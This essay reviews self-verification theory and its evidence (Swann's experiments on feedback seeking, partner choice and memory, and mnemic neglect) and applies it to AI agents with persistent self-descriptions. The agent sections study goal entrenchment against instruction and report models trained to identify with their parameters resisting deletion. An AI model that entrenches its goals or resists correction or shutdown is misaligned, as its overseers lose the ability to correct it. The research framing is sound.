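# Self-verification theory and goal entrenchment in AI agents that remember themselves

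## Self-verification theory and the question it raises about AI agents

Self-verification theory, from social psychology, tries to explain how people hold on to their existing opinions of themselves. Decades of abuse by her family had convinced the memoirist Tara Westover, for example, that she was worthless, and when a professor praised her, she wanted the professor to shout at her instead. "Praise was a poison to me; I choked on it," she wrote in *Educated* (2018). In *The Saboteur Within*, Ashokkumar and Swann describe her reaction as an extreme form of the wariness most people feel when praise contradicts what they firmly believe about themselves.

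The psychologist William Swann, of the University of Texas at Austin, developed self-verification theory from 1981 on. It holds that people seek, notice, remember and believe information because it matches their existing self-views, even when it is unflattering. This is called *self-verification*. A *self-view* is a belief about one's own traits, abilities or worth, such as "I am dislikable". The rival motive is *self-enhancement*, a preference for information that makes one look good, whatever one's self-view. *Self-certainty* is how sure a person is of a given self-view. According to the theory, people self-verify most when self-certainty is high.

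Some AI systems now keep written descriptions of themselves, which they read before they act and sometimes rewrite. The psychology can help us ask more precisely whether such a system would lock in its current goals, much as Westover held on to her low opinion of herself, but it isn't enough on its own to settle the question.

### Origins of the theory

The idea goes back at least to Prescott Lecky's *Self-consistency, a theory of personality* (1945), a short book that his former students at Columbia University assembled from his notes and lectures after his death in 1941. Lecky pictured a personality as a set of values that fit together, with a person's valuation of himself at the centre. *The Self-Concept Revisited* (Epstein, 1973) reports that he allowed for only one major motive, the striving for unity. Lecky wrote that a new value that clashes with the centre "meets with resistance and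 is likely, unless reorganization occurs, to be rejected" (quoted in *Kelly and Lecky*, Soffer, 1999). He thought this resistance was natural, and necessary if a person was to remain an individual at all. He also tied unity to foresight, since someone who cannot anticipate events has to keep making sudden readjustments.

According to Swann and Bosson in *Self and Identity*, most social psychologists of the 1960s adopted the sociologist Erving Goffman's account of people as actors who take on whatever identity will win their audience's approval. That account leaves little role for a lasting self-view. But Secord and Backman were still developing Lecky's idea in 1965, and Swann (1987), in *Identity Negotiation*, singles them out among his forerunners.

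Swann came to the subject through an anomaly in experiments he ran with Mark Snyder in the late 1970s on how one person's expectations change another's behaviour. Participants whom others took to be hostile grew aggressive, and those taken to be extraverted became sociable. But some participants resisted these expectations. They evidently had their own views of who they were and tried to make others share them. Swann and Read published experiments on this in 1981, and Swann set out the theory in a 1983 chapter, *Self-Verification: Bringing Social Reality into Harmony with the Self*.

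### Why anyone would keep an unflattering self-view

Children form self-views by watching how others treat them, and they become surer of those views as the evidence accumulates. By mid-childhood, according to *Do People Embrace Praise Even When They Feel Unworthy?* (Kwang and Swann, 2010), they begin to prefer evaluations that confirm what they already think of themselves. A badly treated child could therefore come to think badly of itself, and the theory offers two reasons why it would still defend that belief as an adult.

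The epistemic reason is that a stable self-view makes the world predictable. Swann, Pelham and Krull (1989), in *Agreeable Fancy or Disagreeable Truth?*, compare stable self-views to the rudder of a ship. Events that fit a self-view make people more confident that they can navigate social life, while events that contradict it make them fear that they don't know themselves. The self-view only has to seem accurate to the person who holds it. A man who wrongly thinks he is dull can still predict how his friends will treat him if they agree.

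Health records give this reason some indirect support. Swann and Bosson cite two 1989 studies in which good events, such as a high grade, predicted better health among people with high self-esteem and worse health among people with low self-esteem. The finding is a correlation, though a later study found the same pattern after controlling for a general tendency towards negative moods.

The pragmatic reason is that self-views guide what people attempt and keep their relationships workable. Someone who believes they lack an ability avoids situations where they would fail badly, and a sudden rise in confidence could lead them into one. Relationships rest on an unspoken agreement about who each person is. Others may patronise someone they underestimate, or make demands that someone they overestimate cannot meet. Kwang and Swann count the guidance of behaviour as pragmatic, while Swann and Bosson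 mention it under the epistemic reason.

Ashokkumar and Swann illustrate life without a stable self through the case of William Thompson, a patient of the neurologist Oliver Sacks. Thompson's memory loss was so severe that he forgot who he was, did not know how to act towards people and could not maintain relationships with them. One case is weak evidence, and a finding reported by Swann and Bosson complicates it. People whose brain injuries prevent them from recalling events in their lives can still judge their own traits accurately, which suggests that a self-view can persist without access to the memories behind it.

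Swann (1987) also mentions a third, cognitive explanation. People tend to seek and rely on evidence that confirms their hypotheses on any subject, presumably because they find it more trustworthy and easier to process. A self-view could survive this way even if the person had no wish to protect it. This complicates the psychology of motives, because a bias in handling evidence would produce some of the same behaviour. The explanation matters more for AI agents, because we can ask whether they have this bias without assuming that they fear not knowing themselves.

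### Why people with negative self-views are the critical test

Most evidence that people like praise cannot distinguish self-verification from self-enhancement, because most people have positive self-views (roughly 70% of an unselected sample, by the figure Swann and Bosson use). For them, a compliment is both flattering and confirming. The two theories make different predictions only about people with negative self-views. Self-enhancement theory predicts that these people will prefer praise too, while self-verification theory predicts that they will prefer criticism that fits how they see themselves.

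Kwang and Swann turn this into a statistical test. Let *P* be the strength of a group's preference for favourable over unfavourable feedback, with *P*₊ for people with positive self-views and *P*₋ for people with negative ones. Then:

- self-enhancement appears as an average preference for the favourable, (*P*₊ + *P*₋)/2 > 0;
- self-verification appears as a difference between the groups, *P*₊ − *P*₋ > 0.

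Both can hold at once. Suppose 90% of the first group and 60% of the second choose a favourable evaluator over an unfavourable one. *P*, the share choosing the favourable evaluator minus the share choosing the other, is 0.8 for the first group and 0.2 for the second. The average is 0.5 and the difference is 0.6, which is evidence for both motives, even though most people with negative self-views still chose the favourable evaluator. The theory's more surprising claim, that such people actively prefer criticism, holds only if *P*₋ is below zero. The phrase "a self-verification effect" can refer to either result, so it is worth checking which one the researchers found.

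The test also requires researchers to measure self-views, and many have not. Kwang and Swann complain that prominent reviewers treated a single 1993 article by Sedikides as proof that self-enhancement is the stronger motive, even though five of its six studies did not measure participants' lasting self-views. In the sixth, the two effects were about equal (correlations of .50 for self-enhancement and .46 for self-verification).

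Researchers can also test self-verification theory on people with high self-esteem. Swann and colleagues asked 486 undergraduates to rate themselves on five attributes, including intellect, sport and looks. Even among those with very high self-esteem, 65% rated themselves below average on at least one. People's self-views differ from trait to trait, so a confident person who thinks she is bad at sport can serve as a test case for that trait.

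### Agents that read a description of themselves

A language model is a program that predicts what comes next in a text. Developers train it on a vast amount of writing and then train it further, usually to answer as a helpful assistant. Training adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that store what it has learned. These stay fixed in ordinary use, so the model itself retains nothing from a session after it ends.

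An agent is a language model inside software that lets it take actions, such as searching files, sending messages and placing orders, then see the results and choose what to do next. To carry information from one session to the next, the agent needs *persistent memory*, which is stored text. Many designs add a *self-description*, a text stating the agent's identity, values and goals, which the software places in the model's input whenever the agent acts. Some also include *reflection*, a step in which the agent rereads its memories and may rewrite its notes or self-description.

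These parts can form a loop in which the self-description influences what the agent does, the agent records what it did, and at the next reflection it uses those records as evidence of what sort of agent it is. The loop doesn't require the agent to want coherence. A line such as "I am cautious" can also remain in the self-description long after the software has discarded the notes that first justified it, much as the patients knew their traits without remembering their lives.

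Text about a self can change what a model chooses. Hao and Ho (2026), in *The Role of Self-Concept in Language Models*, trained five openly available models on plain statements about what the word "I" refers to. They trained separate versions of each model to identify with its parameters, its goal, its running process, its preferences or its family of related models. The training dialogues contained no wishes, intentions or value judgments. Hao and Ho then described a maintainer who proposed to end one of these things. Models trained to identify with their parameters rejected the deletion of those parameters 45 percentage points more often than the original models. Resistance to other kinds of change mostly fell.

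The result for goals was weaker. Models that identified with their goal were 46 points more likely to put it first when choosing what to carry into a new deployment, but only 8 points more likely to reject its replacement. The study also leaves open how agents with persistent memory would behave. Hao and Ho trained the self-conception into the parameters, whereas an agent with persistent memory reads its self-description as text that someone can edit. They also measured choices in described scenarios, not conduct over months of work.

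### Entrenchment, drift and return to the default

Suppose a firm uses an agent to buy its supplies. The agent's self-description reads: "I am a frugal buyer. My goal is the lowest price." Over several months the agent fills its memory with records of bargains. Then the cheap suppliers start to deliver late, and the firm tells the agent to put reliability first.

One possible outcome is *entrenchment*, in which a goal or self-conception persists despite contrary evidence or instruction. The agent keeps choosing the cheapest supplier, and perhaps records each late delivery as bad luck. Another is *drift*, a gradual change in an agent's goals or self-description that nobody decided on. Each reflection rewords the text a little, and after a hundred reflections the text describes a "partner to our suppliers" instead of a frugal buyer. The agent might also revert to the *model default*, the character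 and preferences a language model shows when it is given no self-description. It would then weigh price against quality as the underlying model ordinarily would. This can happen while the self-description stays unchanged, so a researcher has to look at the agent's purchases as well as its text.

A goal's persistence is weak evidence that it is entrenched, because the goal may never have been challenged. If an agent still chooses suppliers on price after six months in which the cheap ones delivered on time and nobody objected, we know only that its goal has persisted. To learn whether the goal is entrenched, we would have to see how the agent responds to evidence that the goal is failing or to an instruction to change it. The same caution applies to people. Someone who has thought badly of herself for twenty years may have a self-view that would withstand any compliment, or she may have received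 few compliments. She may also have chosen friends who wouldn't compliment her, in which case self-verification has kept her self-view from being tested.

Even a challenge can give misleading results if the researcher does not know the model default. Suppose the underlying model favours reliable suppliers by default. An agent that returns to that default will appear to have obeyed the firm's instruction. If the model instead favours low prices, an agent that ignores its self-description will appear entrenched. Positive self-views create the same difficulty for psychologists, who address it by studying people whose self-views differ from what anyone would like to hear. Agents are likewise informative when their self-descriptions differ from the model default.

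Agents are easier to study than people in one respect, because an experimenter can delete an agent's self-description and see what behaviour remains. The *hysteresis ratio* is the share of a behavioural change that remains after its visible cause has been reversed. Suppose a model picks the cheapest supplier 40% of the time with no self-description or memory, and 80% of the time after months as a frugal buyer. The experimenter then removes the lines that describe it as frugal but leaves its accumulated memory in place, and the figure drops to 50%. The ratio is (50 − 40)/(80 − 40), or 0.25. It would be zero if the change had disappeared entirely and one if all of it had remained. A high ratio shows that something besides the deleted text now supports the behaviour. It takes a separate measurement to find out whether that support would also withstand an instruction to stop.

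### The steps from seeking to resisting

Swann and colleagues trace self-verification through the stages of a social encounter, and each stage has a counterpart in an agent. People first *seek* confirmation by choosing partners and asking questions likely to support their self-views, as an agent may choose which files to open or which results to check. They *attend to and remember* feedback selectively, while an agent's software selects which records to store and which to put back into the model's input. People *judge* confirming feedback to be more accurate than disconfirming feedback, and an agent too may treat a report of its own failure as unreliable. People with high self-certainty often *resist* when someone contradicts them outright, and the firm in the example would find out at this stage whether its instruction had worked.

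A goal can become entrenched even if the agent isn't biased at every step. An agent could accept each correction at once, agree that reliability matters, and place its next order accordingly. But if its memory then returns forty old notes about bargains and omits the correction, the agent will go back to buying frugally the next day.

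## How people seek out feedback that confirms their self-views

People can protect a self-view before anyone comments on it by choosing whom to ask for feedback and what to ask about. Swann and Read studied these choices in *Acquiring Self-Knowledge: The Search for Feedback That Fits* (1981). Participants chose which questions another person would answer about them, and they favoured questions likely to bring answers that confirmed their self-views. For example, a woman who thought of herself as unassertive might ask about the times she gave way in an argument.

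According to Swann's 1987 article, men and women behaved alike in these experiments, and participants sought confirming feedback even when they had to spend their own money to get it. They also sought it on traits that are neither good nor bad, where a wish for praise would not favor either answer. The effects were modest. Kwang and Swann put the correlation between self-view and choice of feedback at .24 among the 79 participants in the first experiment and .20 among the 120 in the second. They found no overall preference for flattering feedback in either.

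In a third experiment, with 74 participants, people said they could learn more about themselves from confirming information than from disconfirming information, and the correlation was .84. The cognitive explanation of self-verification would predict this. Comfort is a less likely explanation, because Swann, Krull and Predmore found in 1987 that people sought confirming feedback even when they had reason to believe it would depress them.

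### Choosing between an admirer and a critic

Swann, Stein-Seroussi and Giesler (1992) recorded people's reasons for choosing between two evaluators by having them think aloud as they decided which one to meet. Each participant had learned that one evaluator had a favourable impression of them and the other an unfavourable one. People with positive self-views preferred the favourable evaluator, while those with negative self-views tended to choose the unfavourable one.

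On the recordings, people with negative self-views liked the praise at first and then grew wary of it. Ashokkumar and Swann quote one participant as saying that the admirer's evaluation "sounds good" but that the critic "seems to know more about me". Another comment was that the criticism was "pretty close to the way I am". These people were drawn to the critic because the criticism matched their own opinion of themselves. *The Trouble with Change* (Swann, 1997) describes them as intensely ambivalent and distinguishes them from masochists, who would savour the criticism.

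People can be wrong about why they choose things, so the remarks are weak evidence of motive. It is also unclear how strong the preference was. Kwang and Swann list the study with 81 participants and a self-verification correlation of .13, which could easily arise by chance in a sample of that size. They list the same correlations (.14 for self-enhancement and .13 for self-verification) for a separate study of roommates, so one of the entries may be a copying error.

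The case for this preference therefore rests mainly on replication, and by 1997 Swann could cite more than a dozen replications from different laboratories. Swann, Wenzlaff and Tafarodi (1992) let participants avoid both evaluators by joining a different experiment. People still preferred to meet the evaluator who saw them as they saw themselves, which suggests that those with negative self-views were not choosing the unfavorable evaluator merely to avoid the favorable one.

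Swann also reports that clinically depressed people are more likely than people with low self-esteem to seek criticism, presumably because they are more certain that they are worthless. The evidence for this is thin. He cites a 1996 study by Giesler, Josephs and Swann, but Kwang and Swann report that the difference between the two groups' choices was not statistically significant.

### Choices made in a hurry

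The recordings suggest that the attraction to praise comes first and the doubts come later. Swann, Hixon, Stein-Seroussi and Gilbert (1990) tested this by leaving people too little time or attention for doubts. They rushed some participants into choosing between an admirer and a critic, and had others choose while rehearsing a phone number. In both cases, people with negative self-views chose the admirer, as did people with positive self-views. With enough time and attention, people with negative self-views chose the critic. Once the distraction ended, participants also reversed their earlier choices and picked the evaluator who confirmed their self-view.

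Swann and his colleagues explain this in two steps. People need only recognise praise to be attracted to it, but to prefer confirmation they must also recall the relevant self-view and compare the evaluation with it. Someone who is rushed or distracted notices that the evaluation is favourable and decides before making the comparison.

Let *a* be the pull of praise and *b* the pull of an evaluation that matches the self-view. The preference for the admirer over the critic is then *a* + *b* for people with positive self-views and *a* − *b* for people with negative ones, so the latter choose the critic only if *b* is greater than *a*. If *a* is 0.2 and *b* is 0.5, the preferences are 0.7 and −0.3, and only people with negative self-views choose the critic. If a distraction prevents people from comparing the evaluations with their self-views, *b* falls to zero and both groups favour the admirer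 by 0.2. In the statistical test described earlier, *a* is the average of *P*₊ and *P*₋, and *b* is half the difference between them.

Swann (2005), in *The self and identity negotiation*, also takes these experiments as direct evidence that self-views cause the choices. People with negative self-views differ from other people in many ways, and any of those differences might explain why they choose critics. But when distraction kept participants from consulting their self-views, the preference for the critic disappeared. This is a good argument against causes that operate without thought, such as an instinctive dislike of cheerful people. It is weaker against causes that also require people to think about themselves, such as a belief that they deserve to hear the worst. The sample was also small in the one experiment of the series that Kwang and Swann include, which had 51 participants and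 a self-verification correlation of .30.

In a footnote to the 1997 article, Swann adds a third phase, in which people with still more time may weigh the benefits and drawbacks of each option. One possible drawback is rejection. In a 1999 study of 47 people, Rudich and Vallacher found that choices of evaluator followed self-views, with a correlation of .36. In their next study, with 50 people, participants thought the critic was likely to reject them, and the correlation reversed to −.62. People with negative self-views now favoured the admirer more strongly than people with positive self-views did.

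Kwang and Swann left the second of these results out of their final analysis because it mixed criticism with rejection, but they regard it as important. In most laboratory studies the evaluator is a stranger, so participants have little to lose if that person dislikes them, much less than they would with a friend or spouse.

### Roommates, spouses and employers

Swann and Pelham found that college students were more likely to plan to change roommates if their roommate's opinion of them clashed with their view of themselves. Swann wrote in 1987 that students with negative self-views were just as eager to leave an admiring roommate as students with positive self-views were to leave a critical one. His 2005 account limits the finding to students with firmly held self-views. Kwang and Swann give a figure of .13 for the 227 students in the published study, which, if correct, means the effect is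 small. The finding also concerns plans to move, which are easier to make than to carry out.

Swann, De La Ronde and Hixon (1994) compared married people with people who were dating. Participants rated themselves and their partners on qualities such as intelligence and reported how close the relationship was. Dating people felt more intimate with partners who thought well of them, whatever their own self-views. Married people felt most intimate with spouses who saw them as they saw themselves, even if that view was negative. Married people with positive self-views felt less intimate with spouses who rated them either extremely favourably or poorly.

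Kwang and Swann calculate a self-verification correlation of .30 for the 165 married participants and zero for the 179 who were dating. The self-enhancement correlation was zero for married participants and .19 for those dating. In an earlier study of married people, Swann and colleagues similarly found that those with negative self-views were more committed to their spouse if the spouse was critical of them than if the spouse admired them.

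The risk of rejection could explain the difference. Kwang and Swann compare dating to an extended qualifying exam. Criticism from a dating partner may mean the relationship is about to end. A committed spouse can be critical without threatening to leave, while a spouse with too high an opinion of their partner may expect more than the partner can deliver. Campbell, Lackenbauer and Muise (2006) found that the longer couples had been together, the more they preferred self-verifying feedback to flattering feedback.

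Some studies of married couples do not fit this pattern. In two studies by Murray, Holmes and Griffin, people were more satisfied with their marriages when their spouses saw them favourably (correlations of .34 and .60), and self-verification had almost no effect. Kwang and Swann point out that these researchers asked about qualities a marriage depends on, such as warmth and affection. Telling a husband that he is cold is close to rejecting him, but he may be glad that his wife knows he is bad at sport.

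Neff and Karney's two studies of divorce (2005) give this explanation some support. Self-verification of specific qualities correlated .14 and .17 with whether couples stayed together, while self-verification of overall worth correlated .03 and −.06. Kwang and Swann used the explanation to sort other researchers' published studies, so the explanation still needs a direct test.

Schroeder, Josephs and Swann used employment records to test the theory outside personal relationships. They measured the self-esteem of 7,758 college students and obtained records of their jobs and pay between 1994 and 1999. Students with high self-esteem were more likely to stay with an employer if their wages rose, while those with low self-esteem were more likely to leave. The pattern appeared only after two years in the job. Swann's explanation is that by then people thought their employer should have known them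 too well to pay them so much.

People with low self-esteem may simply have been worse at their jobs, and resigned or lost them for that reason. The pattern remained when the researchers controlled for how able the students thought they were. This is some evidence against that explanation, but self-rated ability is an imperfect measure of performance.

### What correlations leave open

Pelham and Swann found a correlation of .65 between the kind of appraisal people preferred from their friends and the appraisal their friends gave. People may have chosen friends who agreed with their self-views, but the friends may also have been perceptive. A man who is bad with money may know it and prefer friends who acknowledge it, and his friends may have noticed the problem themselves. Their low opinion may also have shaped his own, or people who would have admired him may have kept their distance, leaving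 him with little choice of friends. In his 1987 article, Swann concedes that it is "very difficult to obtain definitive support" for the idea that people seek out confirming company.

Following people over time can rule out some of these explanations. In his 2005 article, Swann reports that over a semester, college students brought their roommates' opinions into line with their self-views more than the roommates' first impressions changed those self-views. This makes it less likely that the roommates had created the self-views they agreed with. But it means that two people can come to agree about one of them even if they didn't choose each other for that reason.

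*Making Sense of Misfortune* (Callan, Kay and Dawtry, 2014) proposes instead that people with low self-esteem accept criticism because they believe they deserve bad outcomes. In one experiment, people on a university campus peeled a label off a questionnaire to see whether they had won or lost £3. The result was pure chance, but those who lost reported lower self-esteem at that moment and felt more deserving of bad outcomes. In other studies, Callan and colleagues linked low self-esteem, through this feeling of deserving bad outcomes, to preferring less favourable opinions from others and to choosing negative feedback during an ability test.

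They also found that recalling a few instances of bad luck could make people want those close to them to see them less favourably. A few minutes of recall probably didn't change anyone's firmly held self-views. A defender of self-verification theory could reply that it changed which self-views came to mind, and that people then looked for opinions to match. Deservingness also doesn't easily explain Swann and Read's finding that people seek confirmation on neutral traits, since nobody deserves to hear that they are unemotional. Self-verification and deservingness may well both contribute when the self-view is negative.

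Van Schie, Whiting and Grenyer (2024), in *How negative self-views may interfere with building positive relationships*, tested how people feel about those who praise or criticise them. They interviewed 43 university students, many of whom had some features of borderline personality disorder, and told them that a panel of three would judge the recordings. Each student then received feedback that the researchers had fixed in advance: 45 words such as "kind", "practical" and "boring". One panel member gave mostly praise, another mostly criticism, and the third mostly words in between.

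Students generally felt closest to the member who praised them. Those with more negative self-views felt less close to that member, by about 0.3 points on a nine-point scale for each extra point of negative self-view on an eight-point scale. They did not feel reliably closer to the critic. This is evidence of self-verification in the sense that people with different self-views responded differently to the member who praised them, but it does not show that people with negative self-views actively prefer criticism.

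The study was not a strong test of that preference, because most of the students did not think very badly of themselves. On average, they rated the negative traits at 3.3 out of 8 and the positive ones at 5.8. Van Schie and colleagues also measured how students felt about the panel, not whose company they would choose. Like nearly all researchers in this area, they measured self-views without changing them, so another trait that goes with a negative self-view could explain the result.

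### The opportunity structure

People build social surroundings that keep confirming their self-views. They do this by choosing whom to spend time with and by displaying what Swann calls identity cues, such as clothes, cars and job titles. Strangers learn from these cues how to treat someone who has not yet spoken. A cue works only if its owner controls it and other people usually respond to it as the owner wishes. Swann calls the resulting surroundings an *opportunity structure*, a term he borrows from the sociologists McCall and Simmons, and compares them to the niche in which an animal finds what it needs.

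People also behave in ways that draw the reactions they expect. In another experiment from 1981, Swann and Read had people who saw themselves as likeable or dislikeable meet someone who had supposedly already formed an opinion of them. Those who saw themselves as likeable generally made a better impression. The difference was greatest when participants suspected that the other person's opinion of them didn't match their own. People who saw themselves as dislikeable drew the least favourable reactions of all when they believed the other person liked them.

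Once these surroundings are in place, they can sustain a self-view with little further effort. Swann notes that legal contracts and inertia keep people in the relationships and institutions they have entered. A woman who chose a critical husband at twenty-five doesn't have to seek criticism at forty, and her self-view may go untested for as long as she stays with him. Similarly, if the purchasing agent described earlier ordered only from the cheapest suppliers, it would collect no records of how the more reliable ones performed. Its memory would then contain no evidence against its goal, even if the software stored every result accurately.

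The partners people choose can also harm them in ways they did not want. Swann warns that spouses often feel that a partner's failings reflect on them, so a spouse who confirms someone's low opinion of herself may go on to reject her altogether. Buckner and Swann reported in 1995 that women with low self-esteem seemed especially likely to marry hostile and domineering men, and that women involved with such men were especially likely to report physical abuse. Kwang and Swann stress that low self-esteem does not mean that a person expects or desires abuse. A woman may want a husband who agrees that she is unintelligent, then find that he is also violent. A critical partner can also undo the effect of encouragement from a therapist or a friend.

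## Attention and memory for confirming feedback

A woman who has surrounded herself with critics will still hear some praise. According to self-verification theory, she will pay less attention to it than to criticism and recall less of it later. Each compliment would do little to change her low opinion of herself, and she would remember mostly criticism when she looked back for evidence about herself. This step of the theory has the closest parallel in an agent that consults its own stored records, but psychologists have the least evidence for it.

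### Swann and Read's experiments

Swann and Read tested attention and recall in *Self-Verification Processes* (1981), which also showed how people draw out reactions that confirm their self-views. In Study 1, people who saw themselves as likeable or dislikable learned that someone had evaluated them. Swann and Read led some to suspect that the evaluation was favourable and others to suspect that it was unfavourable. Everyone then read statements the evaluator had supposedly made. These were vague enough to apply to anyone, so their content could not explain why some people read them longer than others.

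People who saw themselves as likeable spent longer reading the statements when they expected praise, while those who saw themselves as dislikable did so when they expected criticism. Kwang and Swann give the correlation as .28 among 64 participants. They did not find that people generally read for longer when expecting praise.

In Study 3, participants listened to another person make positive and negative statements about them and, after a short delay, recalled as many as they could. People who saw themselves as likeable remembered more of the positive statements, and people who saw themselves as dislikable remembered more of the negative ones. According to Swann, the tendency was strongest when participants had expected the statements to confirm their self-view. Judging by Study 1, this is when they would have paid the most attention.

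Both groups heard praise and criticism, so a general tendency to remember criticism better can't explain the result. Mood is harder to rule out, because people who think they are dislikable are probably sadder on average, and sad people tend to recall unpleasant things more easily. An experiment on neutral traits, like those Swann and Read used to study which questions people ask, would be less open to this objection.

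Swann also cites two older experiments, by Silverman (1964) and Crary (1966), in which people recalled more incidental information about a task when their feedback on it had confirmed their self-view. This is weaker evidence of better memory for confirming feedback than it may seem, because the details people recalled were not the feedback itself. Someone surprised by a result may be too preoccupied to notice much else, yet remember the result very well.

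### Encoding, retrieval and reporting

Someone who thinks she is dislikable could write down more criticisms than compliments for several reasons. She may have taken in more of the criticisms as she listened, which psychologists call selective encoding. She may have taken in both equally but recall the criticisms more easily because her opinion of herself reminds her of them, which is called selective retrieval. Or she may remember both equally well but give a biased report, leaving out compliments she would feel foolish repeating or filling gaps by guessing what people usually say about her.

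These explanations have different consequences. If she never took in a compliment, it is lost. If she took it in but can't recall it, a friend's mention of it could bring it back. If only her report is biased, the compliment may already be affecting what she thinks of herself.

Swann and Read's experiments cannot fully separate these possibilities. Study 1 measured attention but not what the readers later remembered. Study 3 measured recall, but the number of statements recalled would look the same under all three explanations. The effect of expectations in Study 3 seems to point to encoding because participants formed them before they listened, but they still held those expectations during recall and may have used them to search their memories or to guess. An experimenter could test this by telling participants what the speaker thought of them only after they had heard the statements.

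A recognition test would also help, with participants picking out the statements they had heard from a list that included new ones. Seeing the statements again would remind participants of them, so a bias that disappears on this test probably arose in retrieval. If a woman who thinks she is dislikable "recognises" criticisms that nobody made, she is probably guessing from her self-view.

Another experiment suggests how selective retrieval might begin. Swann and Hill (1986) gave some people who saw themselves as emotional or unemotional a "diagnosis", supposedly written by student clinicians, that either agreed with their self-view or contradicted it. Others received no diagnosis. In what they thought was a separate experiment, the participants then judged whether various adjectives described them. Those whose self-view had been contradicted answered faster than the other two groups, but only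 for adjectives related to emotionality.

The contradiction had apparently reminded participants of their self-view, which could have prompted memories that matched it, though Swann and Hill did not measure those memories. Their result also means that participants had noticed the unwelcome diagnosis, so people do not simply ignore everything that contradicts them.

### One usable study of recall

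Kwang and Swann gathered the studies that could compare self-verification with self-enhancement, and only one of them measured recall. In that study, a 1998 experiment by Story with 22 participants, the correlation was .50 for self-verification and .45 for self-enhancement. Because the sample was so small, the 95% confidence intervals are wide, running from about .10 to .76 for self-verification and from about .03 to .73 for self-enhancement. Both motives may affect recall, but this study can't establish which matters more or whether either effect is large.

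Kwang and Swann also define recall differently from Swann and Read, as remembering results "as being more positive or negative than they were". A student who scored 60% and remembers 50% has distorted the result but hasn't forgotten receiving it. Story's experiment and Study 3 therefore support each other less directly than they would if both had counted remembered statements.

Kwang and Swann could not calculate effect sizes for Crary's experiment or for a 2004 study by Sedikides and Green, because the reports contained too little data. Their list of cognitive studies omits Study 3. They also left out the recall results of two experiments by Shrauger and Kelly (1988), with 31 and 39 participants, because almost everyone had correctly recognised all the feedback they received. That is a reason to exclude the results from a comparison, but it is also evidence that people can remember feedback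 accurately whether or not it fits their self-view.

The final analysis of cognitive studies included 3,974 people, of whom 22 contributed data on recall and 64 on attention. Its average self-verification effect, .30, comes almost entirely from studies of whether people believed feedback and how they explained their successes and failures, so it would be a mistake to cite it as evidence about memory.

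### Do people remember what surprises them?

There are good reasons to expect the opposite bias, toward information that contradicts a self-view. Although information that fits a self-view is easy to connect with what a person already knows, people may dwell on contradicting information because it surprises or upsets them. For example, most people can remember an insult they thought was completely wrong.

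Hastie and Kumar argued in 1979 that people are especially likely to recall evidence that contradicts their expectations of someone. Swann replied in a footnote to his 1987 article that their result came from a confound between expectation and *set size*, the number of items of each kind. When most of what people learn about someone fits their impression, the exceptions form a small set, and people usually recall a larger share of a small set than of a large one.

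Suppose people read about twelve honest acts and three dishonest ones by a man they believe to be honest, and later recall six of the honest acts (half) and two of the dishonest ones (two-thirds). The dishonest acts may have been more memorable because they were surprising, or just because there were fewer of them. Swann cites experiments by Hemsley and Marmurek (1982) and by Bargh and Thein (1985) that avoided this problem. In these experiments, people remembered information better when it confirmed well-formed beliefs.

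In a 1992 meta-analysis, Stangor and McMillan found that people generally recalled information better when it contradicted their expectations. People scored higher on confirming information in recognition tests that were not corrected for guessing, where biased reporting would be most likely to be mistaken for memory.

This research mostly concerns impressions of other people, often formed only minutes earlier. A self-view is usually much older and better supported, so it may be closer to the "well-formed beliefs" Swann had in mind. But a person who is very sure of a self-view also has more reason to be surprised when someone contradicts it. Neither side's results necessarily apply to memory for feedback about oneself.

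### Mnemic neglect

Constantine Sedikides and Jeffrey Green have studied a different bias, which they call *mnemic neglect*. Sedikides's *Mnemic Neglect* (2016) defines it as poorer recall of self-threatening feedback than of other feedback. Green Lab's *Mnemic Neglect* describes the usual experiment, in which people form an impression from a list of behaviours. Some read the list as a description of themselves, and others as a description of a stranger called Chris. The behaviours are positive or negative and concern traits either central or peripheral to the self-concept.

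People who read about themselves recall fewer negative behaviours related to central traits than people who read about another person, Chris, but they have no such difficulty with peripheral traits. The comparison with Chris rules out the possibility that the behaviours are simply hard to remember. Sedikides and Green found the effect both when people only imagined that the list described them and when they believed it came from a computerised personality test. The effect is stronger when people think the feedback can accurately detect a weakness, and it disappears if they have first had a chance to affirm their worth in some other way.

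Sedikides and Green (2009) connect this with autobiographical memory, where they argue that people recall pleasant events better than unpleasant ones. On this point they disagree with Baumeister and colleagues (2001), who concluded that people recall bad things better than good ones.

For most people, threatening feedback also contradicts their self-view, so mnemic neglect and self-verification both predict that they will forget it. As with self-enhancement, the predictions differ only for people with negative self-views. Someone who believes she is cruel should forget being called cruel if people forget unflattering feedback, but remember it if they forget feedback that contradicts their self-view.

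Swann and Read's Study 3 included people with negative self-views, and the result favoured self-verification. Sedikides and Green could reply that criticism no longer threatens someone who already accepts it. That would reconcile mnemic neglect with Study 3, but only by making threat depend on the existing self-view, which would bring the two accounts much closer together. Few experiments have studied people with firmly negative self-views, and more would be needed to separate the accounts.

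Research on mnemic neglect has gone further in separating encoding from retrieval. *The Waxing and Waning of Mnemic Neglect* describes a proposed mechanism in which people stop thinking about threatening information too early to connect it with other things they know about themselves, such as memories of their past behavior. Without those connections, the information is hard to recall without a prompt.

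Green, Sedikides and Gregg (2008), in *Forgotten but not Gone*, tested whether the information is lost for good. In two experiments, people had poor recall of threatening feedback about themselves but could still recognise it, so they must have encoded at least some of it. On this account, the bias begins in how people process feedback and shows up when they try to retrieve it, so it may involve both encoding and retrieval. This also suggests that a reminder could recover much of what a person seems to have forgotten.

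### Remembering which character others chose

Brietzke, Barbarossa and Meyer (2024), in *Get out of my head*, studied memory for feedback using the television comedy *The Office*. They recruited 42 undergraduates who had watched the programme, and analysed data from 41. For each pair of characters they were shown, the students chose the one they identified with more. They also sent in a short video of themselves, believing that students at other universities would watch it and make the same choices about them. Later, in a brain scanner, they saw those choices, which the researchers had made up.

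Feedback was "consistent" when the evaluator chose the same character from a pair as the participant had. Half of the 58 choices were consistent, so the number of items could not favour either kind. Participants also saw feedback about another student, whose video they had watched and for whom they had chosen characters. Afterwards, they took a surprise test in which they said which character each evaluator had chosen, or that they did not remember.

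The abstract reports that participants "remembered more feedback inconsistent with their self-views", but the comparison is with feedback inconsistent with their views of the other student. That difference was large (1.22 standard deviations). The comparison that matters for self-verification theory is between confirming and disconfirming feedback about the self, and there Brietzke and colleagues found no significant difference. With only 34 people, they could have missed a small effect in either direction.

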